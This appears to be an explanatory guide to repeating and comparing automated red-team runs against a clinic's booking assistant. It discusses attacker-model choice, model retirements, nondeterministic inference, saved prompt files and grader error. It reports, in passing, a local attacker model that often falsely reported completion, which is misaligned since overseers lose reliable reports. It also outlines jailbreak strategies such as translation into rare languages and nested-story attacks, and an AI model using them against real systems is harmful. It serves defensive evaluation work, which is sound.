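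A model's general ability may be a poor guide to how well it writes attacks. In *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming*, Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) had four models attack one another with 100 goals and scored the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The open-weight Mixtral averaged 1.84 as an attacker and the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo 1.49. Mixtral was also the easiest to break, and models that were easier to break tended to attack better. One likely reason is that the safety training that protects a model as a target also makes it less likely to write attacks, though the comparison covers only four models, all now obsolete.

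Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They used only attackers that no longer refused, so that attackers' refusals wouldn't affect the comparison. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam covering many academic subjects. Scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics. The study used hosted models only as targets, so it can't show whether they attack better than local ones.

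Together these results support part of what Promptfoo claims. A small local model chosen without testing is likely to be a poor attacker, because it may refuse, drift or lack the ability. The largest open-weight models, however, have matched or beaten some hosted models in direct comparisons. It is hard to say whether the gap is shrinking, since each study used different models and a different task. None of the studies tested the attackers on Promptfoo's own servers, so the company's claim about those is untested. The clinic could try two or three local candidates and one hosted model on its own 50 goals, count the refusals, and read a sample of the prompts.

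Panfilov and colleagues also found that success drops sharply once the target becomes more capable than the attacker. This is a problem for a tester who keeps the same local model for years. If the clinic's developers move the assistant to a newer and more capable model in June, an attacker model chosen in January will probably succeed less often. Some of that drop would reflect better resistance to attackers as capable as the January model, but criminals could be using newer models by then.

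## How much an attacker model changes between runs

The clinic's ASR can differ between January and June because the attacker changed, even if nobody changed the booking assistant. The provider may have pointed the attacker model's name to a newer version or altered the service behind it. The red-teaming tool may now give the model different instructions. Even an unchanged model can write different attack prompts when it receives the same request twice.

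Chance variation mostly averages out over many attempts, but replacing the attacker model can raise or lower the ASR however many attempts the clinic makes, so the two problems need different remedies.

### When the name points to a new version

A snapshot is a fixed version of a hosted model. According to OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra*, snapshots let developers "lock in a specific version" so that its behaviour stays consistent. An alias is a name that the provider moves from one version to the next. Google Cloud offers aliases that switch automatically to each new stable Gemini model.

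The model behind an alias can change often. According to Google, `gemini-flash-latest` switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. If the clinic had used that alias in late January and again in June, it would have tested its assistant with two different attackers without changing its configuration.

Testers can't always recognise a snapshot by its name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for a longer, dated name, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates with that generation. OpenAI lists a single undated name for GPT-6 Astra under the heading "Snapshots", so a tester can't be sure whether that name will ever point to a different version.

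Choosing a snapshot protects the clinic only until the provider retires that snapshot. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for public models (*Model deprecations*).

| Model | Announcement | End date | Notice | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
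| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | They fail |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | They fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 62 days | They fail |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days | Google sends them to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | None | Google sends them to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

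OpenAI gave three months' notice before shutting down GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, half of what it promises for generally available models, and didn't explain the shorter notice. OpenAI's shutdown schedule affects red-teamers because Promptfoo's default attacker, GPT-5, shuts down on 11 December 2026, and GPT-4.1, which Promptfoo recommends, shuts down on 14 January 2027.

Claude snapshots have recently lasted little more than a year. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 between 12 and 14 months after the dates in their names. A clinic that tests every January and June could therefore use one of them for two or perhaps three runs.

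When Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after releasing it, requests for that exact version started returning answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A tester who had avoided aliases would still have received attack prompts from a different model. This rerouting is worse for testers than a shutdown, because when a request fails, the run stops and the tester notices.

A provider can also keep a model running but close it to new users. Since 18 September 2026, Google has limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who have actively used them before. The clinic might still be able to repeat its run on one of those models, but an outside auditor who had never used them could not.

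Retirement dates may also depend on where the tester buys access. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer on Google's forum points out that Google's API page listed no shutdown date for that model, while its enterprise platform listed 20 October 2026. Amazon Bedrock sets its own dates for Claude models, so a snapshot removed from Anthropic's API may remain available on Bedrock for a while.

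A tester who fine-tunes an OpenAI model to write attacks also risks losing it, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models. From 6 January 2027, its remaining self-serve customers will no longer be able to train new ones. An attacker model built on GPT-4.1 would stop working a week later, and the tester couldn't train a replacement the same way.

Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires models, researchers lose access to ones they need for comparative studies. It has promised to preserve its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again, but it hasn't set a date. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after it shuts down a model, but this would be expensive for a clinic that needs only 50 attack prompts.

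### When the service changes behind the same name

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. Anthropic warns that a model's ID can stay the same while the systems around it change, including the router that sends each request to a server, the safety classifiers and the logic that selects each token. It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor.

For a red-teamer, the classifiers are probably the most important of these, because a stricter one could block requests that previously went through. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists more refusals of previously supported requests among the effects of silent updates. It also argues that providers change the weights themselves without changing the address that customers call. Anthropic says it doesn't change the weights behind an existing model ID.

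Faults can change a service too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. In its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Choosing a snapshot didn't protect users, because the fault wasn't in the weights. If the clinic had generated 500 attack prompts in that hour, and the bug had affected requests at random, about 80 requests would have gone to the wrong servers.

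The symptoms at first looked like normal variation, so a tester could easily have blamed chance. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* quotes the company's assurance that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". That rules out a deliberate policy of reducing quality, but the clinic's ASR would have changed either way.

### What audits of hosted models found

Most providers don't publish reports like Anthropic's, so researchers have tried to detect changes from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted endpoints (the addresses that customers call) from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each request asked for a single token and its log probability, the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. The researchers looked for sudden departures from each endpoint's recent average and found 37 suspected changes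 on 29 of the 189 endpoints.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, although anyone can download those weights and check how the original behaves. That would be less surprising if most of the 189 endpoints served open-weight models. When the researchers asked some providers to confirm earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

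This method can't monitor some of the newest attacker models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting log probabilities when reasoning is on, and developers can't turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra.

Other audits test whether an endpoint runs the advertised model. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an earlier test that flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints because their output distributions differed from the one expected of the advertised model. The cause may be innocent, such as a provider rounding the weights to fewer digits to save memory, but the clinic's attacker would still differ from the one it chose.

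Auditors have to distinguish ordinary differences from the substitution of another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) measures how unlikely each response would be if the claimed model had written it. On 26 endpoints that served the claimed model, it raised false alarms at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a provider secretly answered 10 percent of requests with another model, it detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Because the auditor needs the real model for comparison, the clinic could check a hosted Qwen or Gemma model this way but not Claude or GPT-6.

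The best-known evidence that hosted models drift is a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). They compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions again, and its answers disagreed in only 2.8 and 7.0 percent of cases, so chance variation is unlikely to explain the large changes. But the study compared separate versions, so it is mainly evidence against using model aliases.

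In a newer study closer to red-teaming, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at updated versions, so outsiders can't tell whether the company replaced the model or changed something around it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also criticises these studies for not stating how small a change their measurements could detect.

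Few customers would run such audits themselves. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a cheaper check, which repeatedly sends a fixed set of ordinary prompts to an endpoint and accumulates evidence that the answers have changed. The clinic could similarly send its attacker model the same 20 harmless requests every month. This would probably detect a new model, but it could easily miss a stricter classifier, which might react only to harmful requests.

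Undetected changes also weaken any report the clinic writes. *Silent Updates* (2026) argues that the model named in compliance documents may not be the one customers are using. Likewise, a report that names the attacker model from January may not describe the one now in use if the provider has since changed the service.

### When the tool changes

With vendor-hosted generation, the vendor can replace the attacker model or its instructions without the tester noticing. If Promptfoo trained a better attacker in March, the assistant would look less safe in June even if it had not changed, and the clinic could not go back to the earlier version of the service.

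The software on the clinic's own computer can also change. A command such as `npx promptfoo@latest redteam run` fetches the newest release, which may contain new plugins, different strategies or another default model. The clinic can specify an exact release number instead, which keeps the local program the same but doesn't prevent changes to the attacker model on Promptfoo's servers.

The attacker model can change without an update. Promptfoo's default route depends on the tester's accounts, so a tester who had none in January and installed Codex in April could get attacks from OpenAI in June with the same configuration file.

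Changing the instructions around a model can affect its performance, as it did in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. For about a month in spring 2026, users complained that its work had got worse. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) summarises the company's explanation, which blamed three product changes: altered default settings, a caching bug, and a line added to the system prompt that lowered scores on one evaluation by 3 percent. The faults also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, but not the API.

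A red-teamer whose attacking agent ran on that toolkit would have had a worse attacker, while a colleague who called the same model through the API would have noticed no change. Red-teaming tools also give the attacker model long instructions, and editing one line of them could do similar damage. Claude Code users saw the results every day, yet Fortune (2026) reports that some still felt "gaslit" by the company's responses before it acknowledged the problem. A clinic that runs two tests a year would be much less likely to notice such a change.

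Testers can also lose their own instructions to the attacker model. OpenAI scheduled its reusable prompt objects, which stored developers' prompts on its servers, for shutdown on 30 November 2026. A tester who had kept the instructions only there would have had to copy them out before that date.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Even if nothing has changed at the provider or in the tool, the clinic's attacker model can write different prompts from one run to the next, because a language model usually chooses each token partly at random.

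At each step, the model gives every possible next token a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, in which z is a token's score and T is the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the attacker model has written "I'm calling about an appointment for my" and has three candidates for the next word: "mother" with a score of 2, "husband" with 1 and "neighbour" with 0. The temperature determines how often the model picks each one.

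| Temperature | "mother" | "husband" | "neighbour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The software then draws a random number to pick a word. A different word can change the rest of the attack, since the assistant might be more willing to help a husband than a neighbour.

The random numbers come from a formula that starts with a number called a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that a tester can often reproduce an output by fixing the model, its input, the sampling settings and the seed. But in a managed service, fixing the seed usually can't remove differences caused by how the provider runs the model.

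An apparently simpler remedy is to set the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the highest-scoring token. The major providers are withdrawing this option:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 models accept a temperature only when reasoning is off, which rules it out for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.
- Google deprecated the setting in July 2026.
- Anthropic's newest API version rejects it, and older versions accept only the default for Claude 4.7 and later models.

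Temperature zero is also a poor fit for red-teaming. The clinic wants five different attacks on the same weakness, and a model that always picks the most likely next token would tend to write the same attack five times.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

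- Adding from left to right, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which the computer stores as 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again.
- Adding the small numbers first, 4 + 4 makes 8, and 1,000 + 8 makes 1,008, which the computer stores as 1,010.

The order of addition can change the result because computers keep a limited number of digits. Each rounding error is small, but a language model adds so many numbers for each token that differences still appear.

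Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why the order changes. The researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics processor and got identical results every time. This is evidence against what had been a common explanation, that the processor's many cores finish at unpredictable times and add their results in whatever order they arrive.

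They blamed batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. When a batch is large, each core can take one request and add up all its numbers in sequence. When a batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits one request's sum among several cores and combines the partial sums. In the example, a single core adding in sequence gets 1,000. If one core holds the 1,000 while another adds the two fours, the combined result is 1,010.

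The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server. The clinic can't see or control this, so the same attack request can give different results at different times.

The difference matters only when two tokens have almost equal scores, but one switched token changes the text that follows. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a case at step 280 of a long answer, where one token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5. This put another token ahead, and the rest of the text diverged.

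Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

Short attack prompts might therefore be identical across runs more often than long ones. But the clinic shouldn't rely on this, because some attacker models now reason at length before they write the prompt, and their runs could diverge during that reasoning.

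### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the changes slowed generation. In a separate test on one graphics processor, an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

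A 60 percent increase adds seconds or minutes to a red-team run of several hundred prompts, but a company that serves millions of customers would have to buy many more processors. This may be one reason hosted services don't work this way by default.

Others have built on this work. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a free program for running open-weight models. Qi and colleagues (November 2026) looked for a method that needs less computation. Their system, BlockLock, gives each protected request a fixed-size place in every batch and fills any unused space. The ordinary software then adds up the request's numbers in the same order whichever other requests share the batch, without any rewriting of the operations.

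With ordinary batching, the tested models produced the same text in 52.59 percent of comparisons when the other requests in the batch changed. With BlockLock, they produced the same text in 100 percent. BlockLock's faster version took less than 1 percent longer than ordinary batching and ran more than twice as fast as vLLM's repeatable mode.

This result is encouraging, but the guarantee covers only one set-up with fixed hardware, software and batch size, and Qi and colleagues state it for temperature zero. Sampling with a seed fits the same design but needs an additional technique. A tester would also have to run the model locally to use BlockLock, unless a provider adopted it.

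Qi and colleagues also found that batch size, Thinking Machines Lab's explanation, isn't the only source of variation. On an H100 processor, one prompt running alone still gave different answers in repeated runs at temperature zero. The cause was a default component that NVIDIA supplies for a central part of the calculation. After they disabled it, every run matched. So a tester who processes one request at a time can still get different answers to the same prompt.

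### Four attackers, 400 runs

These experiments measured whether a model repeats its text, while *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (Erdem, 2026) measured whether attackers get the same results. Earlier studies had typically run each model between one and ten times. Erdem ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server, with the same instructions and a limit of 25 steps. Three models were hosted, and the fourth ran locally through Ollama.

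The server had three weaknesses: a website open to database injection, a remote login with a weak password and a file store that anyone could read. The models issued commands to attack a network rather than writing prompts to mislead a chatbot, so the figures can't predict how much the clinic's attack prompts would vary.

| Attacker | Where it ran | Temperature | Runs that broke all three services | Different sequences of attack stages in 100 runs |
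|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 0.3 | 85 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 1.0 | 61 | 28 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 0.3 | 56 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Local | 0.3 | 25 | 69 |

A single attack run with GPT-4o mini had almost even odds of complete success, and the model took a different route nearly every time. Gemini was more consistent, but it still broke fewer than three services in 15 of 100 runs.

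Running a model locally doesn't make it consistent if the tester leaves its sampling unrestricted. The local model took 69 different routes, more than Gemini and fewer than GPT-4o mini. Its most common failure, in 52 runs, was reporting completion too early.

The Claude figures need the most care. Erdem's program sent no temperature to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. More seriously, 91 of Claude's 1,135 calls returned an error because Anthropic's servers were overloaded, which cut 39 runs short. The other 61 runs all broke every service. Without the overload, the experiment might have recorded a success rate close to 100 percent. The interrupted runs probably also looked alike, which would help explain the low number of routes.

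An early draft of the study counted those errors as safety refusals and reported that Claude refused 42 percent of the time. Erdem corrected this after reading the full logs. A red-teaming tool that records every missing answer as a refusal or a failed attack could produce the same miscount, and nobody would notice unless the logs kept the original error message.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the local model saw its whole conversation history, while the hosted models saw only about the last five exchanges. Erdem's program also pushed models to continue when they got stuck, so some of the consistency comes from the program.

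Erdem collected the data in late March 2026, and much of the experiment is already hard to repeat. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 from its own API eleven weeks later. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini in January 2027, and Google now offers Gemini 2.5 models only to people who have used them before. Anyone can still download the local model.

### How steady local generation is

Local weights stay fixed only if the clinic keeps the files. The publisher of a model in Ollama's library can replace the file behind a name such as `qwen2.5-coder:14b`, so a fresh download in June might bring a different model.

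Once the files are safe, the next thing to keep constant is the inference engine, the program that runs the model. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that engines sample tokens differently. Ollama and the Hugging Face library draw one random number between 0 and 1 and find where it falls among the cumulative probabilities. vLLM draws a random number for every candidate token, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability and picks the token with the highest total.

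Ollama and vLLM can generate different attacks from the same seed because they use random numbers differently. In the earlier example at temperature 1, Ollama draws one number and picks "mother" if it falls between 0 and 0.67, or "husband" if it falls between 0.67 and 0.91. A draw of 0.7 therefore gives "husband". vLLM draws a number for each word, adds it to the logarithm of that word's probability, and picks the word with the highest total. The three logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, so draws of 0.4, 0.1 and 1.0 give totals of −0.01, −1.31 and −1.41, and vLLM picks "mother". In the long run, both methods choose any given word at the same rate. If the clinic moved from Ollama to vLLM between January and June, it would lose the exact prompts but keep roughly the same attacker.

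*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that results vary less between runs with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones. But 32-bit numbers take twice the memory, so a 70-billion-parameter attacker would need 280 GB for its weights instead of 140 GB. Rounding the weights to 4 bits produces a slightly different model, which is harmless for a comparison if both runs use the same rounded file.

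Fu and colleagues also measured how much token probabilities vary on a single graphics processor, the usual hardware for a small local set-up. They ran four open-weight models in batches of 2 to 16 requests and changed the other requests in each batch. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The pattern was similar across models and processors. When an attacker model invents a cover story, many of its word choices, such as "mother" or "husband", probably fall in the middle of that range, so its text should vary more than a factual answer would.

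The clinic can reduce this by sending one request at a time, which makes the run slower, or by using a repeatable mode such as SGLang's. It would also need to keep the same processor and software versions. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different graphics processor or a different version of PyTorch, the software library most of these programs use, may return a different value from the same calculation. Replacing a broken card with a different model or installing a routine update could therefore prevent exact repetition.

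For most purposes, the clinic doesn't need that much control. If it wants identical attack prompts, it can save January's and send them again. If it wants fresh attacks from the same attacker, small numerical differences matter little, because they rarely make the prompts consistently stronger or weaker, and more attempts reduce the noise they add. If the provider has replaced a hosted attacker, the new one may be stronger or weaker on every goal, and more attempts won't correct for that.

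## How to repeat a red-team run and compare the results

A clinic that repeats its January test in June may want to send the assistant the same prompts, send new prompts from the same kind of attacker, or check whether January's conclusion still holds. The clinic needs to prepare differently in January for each aim.

| Aim | What the clinic has to keep from January | Question it can answer in June |
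|---|---|---|
| Identical prompts | The text of every attack prompt | Does the assistant resist these particular attacks better than before? |
| The same distribution of prompts | The attacker model, its instructions and its settings | Does the assistant resist this attacker better than before? |
| The same conclusion | The goals, the definition of a failure and a full account of the method | Would another competent tester agree about the assistant? |

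The distribution is the set of prompts an attacker model might write for a goal, and the probability of each. To sample from it again, the clinic needs to run the January model with the same instructions but new random seeds, because the old seeds would at best reproduce the old prompts. It can do this if it has stored the model's weights, but can't count on it with a hosted model.

Red-team runs with different attackers, graders and prompts can support the same conclusion. If two testers with different tools both get a clinic's assistant to reveal another patient's appointment, they have shown that the clinic has a problem, even without an attack success rate. Showing that the assistant is safer than it was in January is harder because it requires comparing two measurements.

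### Generating once and running the saved file

Promptfoo splits a run into two commands. `promptfoo redteam generate` writes the attack prompts to a file, `redteam.yaml` by default, and `promptfoo redteam eval` reads that file, sends the prompts to the target and grades the replies. The clinic can run the first command once, in January, and the second in both months.

A third command, `promptfoo redteam run`, does both jobs and is riskier for comparisons. It generates new prompts whenever it detects a change in the configuration, so a tester who corrects one line of the purpose description in May will get different prompts in June. Upgrading the software can also cause new prompts to be generated. According to Promptfoo, the tool now uses a different kind of fingerprint to detect changes, and it will regenerate files that have the older kind on the next generation run. The clinic should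 keep a copy of the January file somewhere the tool won't overwrite it.

The instructions Promptfoo generates for AI coding agents similarly recommend `redteam eval` for "stable apples-to-apples runs", and fresh generation only when the set-up has changed or the user wants new prompts. The sample commands also switch off the cache, which stores replies for reuse. If the developers had replaced the model behind the assistant without changing its address, a stored reply from January could hide the change.

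The file should contain every prompt, including those that did not succeed. Suppose 12 prompts succeed in January, each would work only half the time, and the clinic saves just those 12. In June about six of them will succeed even if the assistant has not changed, so its failures will seem to have halved. Promptfoo has a filter that reruns only the tests the target failed, which is useful for checking a repair, but the resulting rate is a poor measure of the assistant as a whole.

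### Why a saved conversation stops fitting

Promptfoo's *Agent Skills for Evals and Red Teaming* warns that adaptive strategies create new attacks during evaluation even when the tester reuses the generated tests, and it advises testers to keep the transcripts. For a strategy such as `jailbreak:meta`, the saved test file therefore holds only the starting points for the attacks.

Replaying a saved transcript can make an assistant look safer than it is if the assistant has changed since the first run. Suppose that in January the attacker model requested Mrs Hall's appointment details, the assistant requested her date of birth, and the attacker model supplied one and got the details. By June the developers have changed the assistant, which now replies that patients must log in first. The replay still sends the next saved message, "She was born on 3 May 1961", and the attack fails, whereas a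 real attacker would try to get around the login.

The clinic could instead paste in the January conversation up to the final answer, including the assistant's old replies, and ask the June assistant to write only that answer. This shows whether the June assistant would still give away the appointment at that point. The method works well for checking one repair, but it doesn't measure overall resistance well because the June assistant might never have reached that point.

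Repeating the adaptive test itself still takes the January attacker model, which is the strongest practical reason to store an attacker's weights.

Transcripts are still worth saving because the clinic can grade them again. If it replaces its grader in May, it can score both January's and June's replies with the new one, so the change of grader can't explain a difference in the rates. Promptfoo's evaluation command can load a file of saved outputs, so the clinic wouldn't need the old assistant for this.

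### The run record

Promptfoo records some of this automatically, but not everything a later tester needs. In its documentation, the example metadata for a generated file includes an identifier, the date and time (noon on 17 August 2026), and the number of model requests (four) and tokens (1,200), but not the name of the model that wrote the prompts.

The fullest official list of what to record comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by a group that includes the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It concerns automated tests of what models can do and explicitly leaves out red-teaming, but most of the list applies equally well. It recommends keeping full logs of the model's answers and the grader's judgments, along with the model version, provider, exact version of the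 code and all settings. For the clinic, the list would look like this:

| What to record | Example | What the clinic can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Exact name or file checksum, provider, any rounding of the weights | Whether June's attacker was the same |
| Tool | Promptfoo release number, plugins, strategies | Whether the instructions to the attacker changed |
| Generation settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, number of attempts, seed | Why the prompts vary more or less than before |
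| Attack prompts | The exact text sent, after any encoding or translation | Which attacks the assistant faced |
| Target | Model, system prompt, code version, safety filters on or off | What the developers changed |
| Replies | Full text, including conversations and error messages | Whether a missing reply was a refusal or a fault |
| Grader | Model, instructions, pass mark, every verdict | Whether the definition of failure moved |
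| Dates | Start and end of each step | Whether a service fault or update overlapped with the run |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file will almost certainly change the code, so a checksum identifies an attacker model more reliably than a name does.

The clinic can use Promptfoo's `--tag` option to label a run with the attacker model's name by hand. It should leave off the settings that reduce memory use by removing prompts, replies or grading results from the saved output. Promptfoo doesn't list a seed among the options for its generate command, which is another reason to save the text instead of planning to regenerate it.

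The record of a run should show what the program actually did, as well as what the tester intended. Erdem discovered the missing temperature setting for Claude only by auditing the program's source code afterwards. The program also deleted and retried any run in which it couldn't identify any stage of the attack, on the assumption that the connection had failed. That is a reasonable rule, but a tester who uses one should save the failed runs, or at least count them, so that others can check whether the rule removed something interesting.

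### When two rates measure the same thing

Even perfectly documented rates may not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each test measures its quantity accurately. They liken a failure of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that adding more patients wouldn't fix.

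Researchers have published comparisons of attacks that mistakenly set success rates based on different numbers of tries side by side. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack had a success rate of 89 percent against Llama 2, compared with 31 percent for the established GCG method. The new attack was counted as achieving a goal if any of 392 replies succeeded, while GCG got one reply per goal. A prompt that works only one time in a hundred has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

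If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. For an attack that works on the clinic's assistant 1 percent of the time, this probability is about 10 percent with ten attempts and about 60 percent with 90. The clinic could therefore raise its ASR about sixfold in June by changing the number of attempts in the configuration from 10 to 90.

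It can't undo such a change by putting its average rate into the formula, because goals differ in difficulty. Suppose one attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time on average across two goals.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average for one attempt | Average for ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% on both goals | 10% | 65% |
| 20% on one goal, 0% on the other | 10% | 45% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in two Llama 2 models. When they raised the temperature, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20 percent except at the highest settings, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose. The higher temperature had spread small chances of success over more of the prompts. To know its one-attempt and ten-attempt rates, the clinic has to count both from the logs.

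*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the grader and the number of attempts can greatly change a result. The study tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0 percent with a simple grader that counted every reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. With a grader built on the language model Qwen3, which checked whether the reply was specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7 percent, and the attack fell from first of the eight to last.

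The researchers read the final replies from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. The keyword grader was clearly wrong to count those as successes, since they contained no harmful answer. Graders differ in more than strictness. A third grader, a trained classifier, found no successes for an attack that wraps requests in a nested science-fiction story, while the Qwen3 grader gave the same attack a 37 percent success rate.

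Against the model Vicuna, the story attack DeepInception did worse than an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request, but did better when the number of attempts was changed.

| Set-up | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original: one reply for DeepInception, up to 25 for rewriting | 32% | 64% |
| Revised: up to five replies for each | 66% | 16% |

The revised set-up also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the complete experiment or claim that the differences were statistically significant, and their three models are small. Still, a gap of 93 points between two graders is hard to attribute to chance. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* also warns that such choices can shift a reported rate by 50 points or more.

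The same study suggests a simple control. The researchers sent Llama 2 the 50 requests 100 times each, with no attack. Under the Qwen3 grader, no request had succeeded with one reply each, but half succeeded at least once with 100 replies. A rough reading by hand gave 42 percent. If the clinic's attacks make ten attempts at each goal, it should also send each goal as a plain request ten times. Otherwise it may credit the attacker model with successes that came from repeated asking.

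### Correcting for the grader

Using the same grader in both months doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a grader can make different mistakes on different assistants. Chouldechova and colleagues express this as an equation:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent and the grader is right 80 percent of the time on each, but the expected ASR is 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other.

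Those figures imply that the grader catches 90 percent of real successes on the first system and wrongly flags 30 percent of failed attacks. On the second, it catches 76 percent and wrongly flags 16 percent. Its overall accuracy is the same on both systems, but the missed successes and wrongly flagged failures offset each other differently in the count of successes.

If the clinic's developers made the assistant chattier in the spring, the grader could easily have changed its habits too. Its longer refusals might contain more that looks like an answer. The clinic can check by labelling some replies by hand in both months, estimating the two error rates, and rearranging the equation:

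α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for the first system and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for the second, which are both 50 percent. With one attempt at each of 50 goals, the clinic doesn't need the correction, because reading all 50 replies would be quicker.

The prompts need checking as well. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten test prompts that one study had classed as forbidden political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. If the clinic's 50 goals included a question about which doctor works on Tuesdays, a helpful answer would wrongly count as a security failure.

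### Is 18 out of 50 worse than 12?

Suppose the clinic settles all this, makes one attempt at each goal, and finds that attacks succeed on 12 of 50 goals in January and 18 of 50 in June. The ASR has risen from 24 to 36 percent, and the developers want to know whether their changes made the system easier to attack.

The answer depends on whether the two runs used the same prompts. If the attacker model wrote a new set in June, the clinic has two separate samples, and the usual test compares the difference between the rates with the difference that chance would normally produce. The combined rate is 30 of 100, so:

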